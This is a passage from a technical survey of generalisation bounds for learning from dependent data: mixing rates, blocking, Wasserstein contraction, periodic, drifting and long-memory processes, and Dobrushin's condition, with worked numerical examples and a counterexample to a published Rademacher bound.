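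Grunewalder and Khaleghi also try a version with the gap set to zero, which uses all the data and needs no bound on the mixing rate. It performed well on the transformed series with at most 300,000 observations. They conjecture that this version is consistent but have not proved it. A proof would justify the estimate without η and γ, but the learner would still need to know something about the mixing rate to say how accurate the estimate is after n steps.

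Autocorrelations are still a useful diagnostic if the learner computes them for several functions of the data, including the losses of the candidate models, and not just for the raw series. For example, suppose a sensor records the absolute value of an AR(1) process with a = 0.9 and gives each reading an independent random sign. The readings have zero autocorrelation at every nonzero lag, but their squares have autocorrelation 0.81^m at lag m.

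The median gives a lower bound on β(m) without assuming a normal model. If two states m steps apart were independent, they would fall on the same side of the median half the time. β(m) is the largest difference, over all events, between the actual probability and the probability under independence, so it is at least the difference between the actual probability of this event and 1/2. For AR(1) with a = 0.5, successive states fall on the same side two thirds of the time, which gives β(1) ≥ 0.167, close to the true 0.185. The exponential transformation preserves the order of the values, so it does not change this bound. Like autocorrelations, this bound can show that an assumed rate is too optimistic, but a learning guarantee needs an upper bound on β.

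### Options for a learner with one record

A learner that assumes a parametric model can derive the rate from it. For example, if least squares on 10,000 observations of an AR(1) process estimates the coefficient *a* as 0.9, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on *a* is about 0.907. Using this limit instead of 0.9 lengthens the blocks from 75 to 81 transitions and weakens the guarantee for 500 models only slightly, from 0.274 to 0.285. It also adds 5 percentage points to the failure probability.

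An error in the form of the model is more serious, and residual checks can detect it only in regions the path has visited. Models with several lags are also difficult. McDonald and colleagues note that nobody had worked out how to calculate the constants in the exponential bound from the parameters of an autoregressive moving-average process. A learner therefore needs an explicit coupling or drift argument of the kind used for AR(1).

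Without a trusted model, a learner with millions of observations, such as those from a long simulation, can estimate β(m) at short lags. It should report the estimates with the assumptions behind them, namely stationarity, the Markov property, the smoothness of the densities, and the values of η and γ used to set the gap.

With a shorter record, the learner can report how the guarantee depends on the mixing rate without estimating the rate. With the same 10,000 observations, 500 models and total failure probability of 0.05 as before, blocks of 40 transitions give a guarantee of 0.2 if β(40) is at most 0.0002. If β(k) ≤ ρ^k, this holds when ρ is at most about 0.81, so that the bound on the dependence falls at least tenfold every 11 steps. Someone who knows how the data arose can judge whether the dependence decays that quickly. If ρ could be as large as 0.99, the guarantee is only the 0.79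 found earlier.

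## Processes that violate geometric ergodicity and weaker assumptions that cover them

A process can violate geometric ergodicity and still be a good source of training data. Some chains return too slowly from distant states. In others, the influence of the past fades, but not when measured in total variation distance. Other processes have no fixed transition rule or no stationary distribution. Each of these cases needs a different weaker assumption, and some learning guarantees still hold in all of them.

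### Slow return from the tails

The random-walk Metropolis algorithm samples from a chosen distribution π. From the current state x, it proposes y = x + a normal step, accepts y with probability min(1, π(y)/π(x)), and otherwise stays at x. Suppose the density of π falls like 1/|x|^{1+r} far from zero, as it does for Student's t distribution with r degrees of freedom. With r = 2, a step from 1,000 to 1,001 lowers the density by only 0.3 percent. The chain therefore accepts nearly every proposal that far from zero and behaves like a random walk, which takes on the order of x² steps to come back from x.

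In equilibrium, the chain is more than √m from the centre with probability of order m^{−r/2}, and it then typically needs at least about m steps to return. So β(m) cannot fall faster than m^{−r/2}. Jarner and Roberts proved in 2007 that convergence from a fixed start follows the same power (recalled in Liu, Zhou and Livingstone, 2026, *A note on diffusive/random-walk behaviour in Metropolis-Hastings algorithms*). According to Gallegos-Herrada and colleagues, this algorithm is geometrically ergodic essentially only when the tails of π are exponentially light. Light tails are necessary because a return from x takes at least about |x| steps, so return times can have exponential tails only if π does.

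A Metropolis chain can be geometrically ergodic even if its acceptance rate is high in the tails. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the proposal usually halves x and adds noise, but with a small probability jumps to about e^{x²}. The jumps become rarer as |x| grows, so the acceptance rate tends to 1. The proposal chain is not geometrically ergodic because of the jumps, but the Metropolis chain is, because it rejects nearly all of them.

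Someone who runs the simulation can change the chain to make it converge faster. The guided walk keeps moving in one direction until it rejects a proposal, which doubles the power from r/2 to r. Proposals with infinite variance can make the power arbitrarily large, according to *The Random Walk Metropolis* (2010). A learner with a recorded trajectory cannot change the chain and needs a bound that allows for slow mixing.

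Wolfer and Alquier give one for β(k) ≤ B/k^b with B ≥ 1. The average of a function between −1 and 1 exceeds its mean by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

n ≥ c · 2^{1/b} · ( (32/ε²)·log(4/δ) )^{(b+1)/b} · (B/δ)^{1/b},

where c is a universal constant. The power (b+1)/b comes from the blocking method. Accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² blocks, and for all the couplings to succeed, the block length k must satisfy k^b ≥ Bμ/δ, where μ is the number of blocks. The blocks therefore have to grow like 1/ε^{2/b}. For b = 1 the sample size grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. For b = 4 it grows like 1/ε^{2.5}, and halving the error takes 5.7 times as much.

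A direct calculation isn't possible because c is unspecified, but numerical values can be derived from the blocking argument. The table uses 500 models, losses between 0 and 1, a total failure probability of 0.05, and training error computed on the kept blocks.

| Bound on β(k) | Observations for a guarantee of 0.1 | Observations for a guarantee of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent data) | 461 | 46,052 |
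| 0.5^k | 14,880 | 2.1 million |
| 0.9^k | 93,248 | 13.7 million |
| 1/k⁴ | 11,904 | 3.8 million |
| 1/k | 19.7 million | 196 billion |

At these accuracies, a chain with β(k) ≤ 1/k⁴ needs less data than a geometrically ergodic one with β(k) ≤ 0.9^k. The exponential bound is smaller once k is large enough, but a learner with a fixed sample may do better with fast power-law mixing than with slow exponential mixing.

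The sample sizes in the last row are large partly because of blocking. If β(k) ≤ 1/k, the covariance between losses k steps apart is at most 1/(2k), so the variance of a model's training error is at most about (log n)/n. Chebyshev's inequality then guarantees an accuracy of 0.1 for all 500 models after about 16 million observations, and 0.01 after 2.1 billion instead of the 196 billion needed with blocking, but the sample size it requires grows almost in proportion to the number of models.

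However, the exponentially small failure probabilities of Hoeffding's inequality are impossible here, because with probability of order n^{−r/2} the Metropolis chain starts too far out to reach the centre in n steps. The training error then depends only on samples from the tail.

Some chains converge more slowly, even on the integers. Wolfer and Alquier describe one that moves at most one step at a time and whose stationary probabilities fall like 1/x². Up to logarithmic factors, its distance from π falls like 1/√t, which corresponds to b = 1/2 and a sample size of order 1/ε⁶.

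### Forgetting that total variation does not register

*Learning from Non-Irreducible Markov Chains* (Sandrić and Šebek, 2021) gives the example X_{t+1} = X_t/2 + χ_{t+1} on the interval from 0 to 1, where χ_{t+1} is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. Each step shifts the binary digits of X_t one place to the right and puts a random digit in front. The stationary distribution π is uniform. When the chain starts from a fixed state, its distribution stays at total variation distance 1 from π, as it does for the earlier chain that divides by three.

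The β-mixing coefficient is also 1 at every lag, because X_m still contains all the digits of X_0, so the blocking method gives no guarantee. But after ten steps those digits change the value of the state by less than 0.001, so they would hardly affect a learner whose losses vary smoothly with the state.

Wasserstein distance captures this. For two distributions μ and ν it is

W(μ, ν) = the smallest possible E|X − X′|,

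where X has distribution μ, X′ has distribution ν, and the minimum runs over all couplings of the two. (Replacing |X − X′| by 1 whenever X ≠ X′ gives total variation distance.) If two copies of the chain use the same coin flips, the distance between them halves at every step. The expected distance from any starting point x to a uniform draw is at most 1/2, so

W(P^t(x,·), π) ≤ ½ · 2^{−t}.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their expected values of any function with slope at most 1. Exponential convergence in this distance therefore makes the expected value of any loss with bounded slope converge exponentially, and the martingale method works as before.

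Sandrić and Šebek turn this into a learning bound for chains that start anywhere and need not be irreducible. They assume a bounded state space and a loss that changes by at most L times the distance between two data points. The loss must also vary smoothly with the model, so that finitely many models, N in number, approximate the whole class closely enough. If W(P^t(x,·), π) ≤ Cρ^t, the model with the smallest training error is within 5ε of the best in the class with probability at least 1 − δ once n is at least about

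128 · (CL/(1−ρ))² · log(N/δ) / ε².

For the coin-flip chain with 500 models, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, this formula requires 2.9 million observations to get within 0.1 of the best model, mostly because its constants are loose. The solution g of the Poisson equation has slope at most 2, and the two possible next states are 1/2 apart, so each martingale difference lies in an interval of length 1, as for independent losses. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, about 2,100 observations are then enough.

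The smoothness condition excludes the ordinary classification error, which jumps between 0 and 1. Some condition of this kind is necessary. If the loss is 1 at fractions whose denominator is a power of two and 0 elsewhere, then from X_0 = 0 the training error is 1 forever, while the expected loss under π is 0. Labels have to be smooth as well. In the coin-flip example, Sandrić and Šebek require the label to be a function of the state with slope below √3, so that the distance between two labelled examples shrinks at every step. With a steeper label, the distance would still shrink, but only later, because the states keep getting closer.

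The factor L² overstates the effect of steepness when losses are bounded. Chen and colleagues measure convergence by the largest difference in expected value over a class of functions that the user chooses to match the losses, and their inequality depends on the sum of these differences over time. For losses between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1,000, the Wasserstein bound on this sum for the coin-flip chain is 500. Capping each difference at 1, its largest possible value, reduces the bound to about 10. The same framework covers deterministic systems, such as a robot under a stabilising controller, that converge to a fixed point but have no noise to make their distributions overlap.

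### A flawed Rademacher bound

The number N can be far too large for rich classes, so *Rademacher Learning Rates for Iterated Random Functions* (Sandrić, 2025) replaces it with a Rademacher complexity. The paper studies iterated random functions, which are chains Z_{t+1} = F(Z_t, θ_{t+1}) with independent random inputs θ_t, and assumes that one step shrinks distances by a factor ρ < 1 on average. Suppose that the chain starts from its stationary distribution, distances are at most 1, and losses lie between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1. Then, by the paper's theorem, the fitted model's excess error is below 4𝓡 + 4ε with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−2ε²n(1−ρ)²). Here 𝓡 is the expected value of (1/n)·sup Σ σ_t·loss(h, Z_t), computed along the dependent path with independent random signs σ_t.

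The theorem is false as stated. Its proof swaps individual observations with those of an independent copy of the path, which is valid only when the observations are independent.

The sticky chain is a counterexample. It stays put with probability 0.99 and otherwise jumps to a random one of a billion points, all at distance 1 from each other, so ρ = 0.99. The true label is always 0, and the class contains every possible labelling. In a million steps the chain visits about 10,000 points. A model that predicts 0 at those points and 1 everywhere else has no training error and a true error of nearly 1. But 𝓡 is only about 0.035, because the random signs mostly cancel during each stay of about 100 steps. With ε = 0.15, the theorem would imply an excess error below 0.75 with probability above 0.97.

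The flaw affects only the complexity term. The proof's bound on the fluctuation of the largest deviation around its mean is sound, and the 2021 bound, which uses a union bound over N models, does not have this flaw.

### Periodic and seasonal processes

The distribution of a periodic chain started from a fixed state does not converge, but averages along its path still do, often quickly. For example, if a two-state chain alternates forever, the fraction of the first n steps it spends in each state is within 1/(2n) of the long-run value of 1/2.

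The spectral inequality of Fan and colleagues covers periodic chains because it depends only on how close the spectrum of (P + P*)/2 comes to 1, not to −1. For the alternating chain, it gives the same guarantee as for independent data. For a deterministic cycle of 12 states, λ = cos 30° ≈ 0.87, so 10,000 observations count as 718 independent ones. Chen and colleagues also cite Liu and Liu's (2021) version of Hoeffding's inequality for periodic chains.

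Seasonal data often have a fixed transition rule only when the state includes the season. Suppose X_{t+1} = 0.9X_t + s_t + noise, where s_t repeats every 12 steps. The transition rule for X_t changes from month to month, but the pair (X_t, month) is a Markov chain with a fixed rule and period 12. Its β-mixing coefficients do not go to zero, because the current month determines every future month.

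However, the learner knows the month, and X_t is a seasonal mean plus an AR(1) process, so given the calendar the dependence still fades like 0.9^m. The blocking method works if every block covers a whole number of years, because all block averages then have the same mean. Lengthening the blocks from 75 to 84 steps achieves this, and the guarantee for 500 models and 10,000 observations weakens only from 0.27 to 0.29. The guarantee applies to the average error over the year. For the error in one month, the learner has to use only the transitions from that month.

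### Random walks and drifting environments

When a = 1, the AR(1) process has no stationary distribution, so the error R(h) is undefined, although least squares still works. If the learner can express its models and losses in terms of the differences X_{t+1} − X_t, which are independent, the standard theory applies.

Differencing doesn't help when the rule changes, as when a sensor slowly loses its calibration. The goal is then a low error at the next step, and past data are informative only as far as they resemble the near future. A discrepancy condition quantifies this resemblance. The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all models in the class, between the expected loss at the next step and the average expected loss over the training period. Adding it to a generalisation bound for the training period gives a bound for the next step. Kuznetsov and Mohri developed theory of this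 kind for non-stationary series, both mixing and non-mixing.

Suppose that each step changes the expected loss of any model by at most 10^-6 and that β(k) ≤ 0.5^k still holds. If the learner trains on the last w transitions, the discrepancy is at most about (w/2) × 10^-6. A longer window reduces the statistical error but raises the discrepancy. For 500 models, the best window has about 55,000 transitions and gives a guarantee of 0.083. Recording more transitions cannot improve this guarantee. If the observations were independent, the best window would have 16,600 transitions and give a guarantee of 0.025.

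The assumed speed of change is the weak point, because a learner can compare different stretches of past data but has to assume how much the process will change at the next step.

### Hidden states and long memory

Observations can fail to be Markov because part of the state is missing from the record. If the next value depends on the last p values, the learner can work with the list of those p values, which is a Markov chain. If the missing part is hidden, such as the regime of a machine, the learner cannot reconstruct it exactly, but bounds based on β still hold if the full state is geometrically ergodic and any observation noise is drawn independently at each step, as with the noisy sensor earlier. Guarantees for methods that estimate a transition matrix from the observations no longer hold, because these methods assume that the observations are Markov.

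Alquier and Doukhan (2026), in *Empirical concentration for chains with infinite memory*, avoid the hidden state altogether and let the next observation depend on the entire past. Let δ_j be the most that changing the observation j steps back can change the distribution of the next one, in Wasserstein distance per unit of change. If Δ = 1 − Σδ_j is positive, then for a loss between 0 and 1 on a finite set of states, the training error of a fixed model is within

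(1/Δ) · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. Dependence multiplies the required sample by 1/Δ².

One of their examples copies the observation j steps back with probability a_j and otherwise draws a fresh one, so δ_j = a_j. If the a_j fall like 1/j³ and add up to 1/2, the process has a long memory, but learning from it takes only four times as much data as independent sampling. If a_1 = 0.9 and the others are zero, the process is the sticky chain, and learning takes 100 times as much data. Estimating a share of time to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence then takes about 73,800 observations, close to the 74,200 required with the martingale method.

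The condition can fail for processes that mix well. Suppose each binary observation equals 1 with probability 0.9 if the last two differ and 0.1 if they agree. Then δ_1 = δ_2 = 0.8, so Δ is negative, although the chain of pairs is uniformly ergodic. The earlier process with two hidden, rarely switching regimes, in which the probability of a 1 is 0.4 or 0.6, violates the condition by much more. When the evidence about the current regime is evenly balanced, a single observation from thousands of steps back can still change the probability that the next one is 1 by about 0.04, so the δ_j add up to far more than 1. The enlarged chain that includes the regime is still geometrically ergodic.

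Alquier and Doukhan also estimate Δ from the path, by counting how the next observation varies with the last K observations. Dividing the estimate by a fixed number slightly above 1 gives a confidence bound that requires no constants from the user, but the bound is valid only beyond an unknown sample size. Their suggested K is about √(log n), which stays below 4 until n reaches 8.9 million, so in most records the estimate misses any influence from four or more steps back.

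### Data without a time order

In a survey of students who influence their friends, the observations depend on each other but have no past or future, so mixing coefficients have no natural definition. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition*, study such data. The influence of observation j on observation i is the largest total variation change in the distribution of i, given all the others, when only j changes. Dobrushin's condition requires the total influence on any one observation, α, to be below 1. If changing observation i moves a function f of the data by at most c_i, then

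P( |f − E[f]| ≥ s ) ≤ 2·exp( −(1−α)s² / (2Σc_i²) ).

If each student has ten friends and each friend can change the probabilities of the student's answers by at most 0.05, α is 0.5. The bound then requires eight times as many students as independent sampling would.

Dagan and colleagues prove that, under this condition, classes of finite VC dimension can be learned from as many examples as independent data would require, up to logarithmic factors. They need a stronger condition on how the observations interact to ensure that the training errors of all models are accurate at once. They also require every observation to have the same distribution, so the theory does not cover drift.

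Time series can also satisfy Dobrushin's condition, but ignoring their order increases the number of observations needed. In the symmetric two-state chain with second eigenvalue λ, each state depends on both its neighbours, which gives α = 2λ/(1+λ²). This is below 1, as the condition requires, for every λ between 0 and 1, but it reaches 0.994 at λ = 0.9. The same task of estimating a share of time to within 0.05 then requires about 534,000 observations, seven times as many as under the bound of Alquier and Doukhan, which accounts only for the influence of the past on the next observation.
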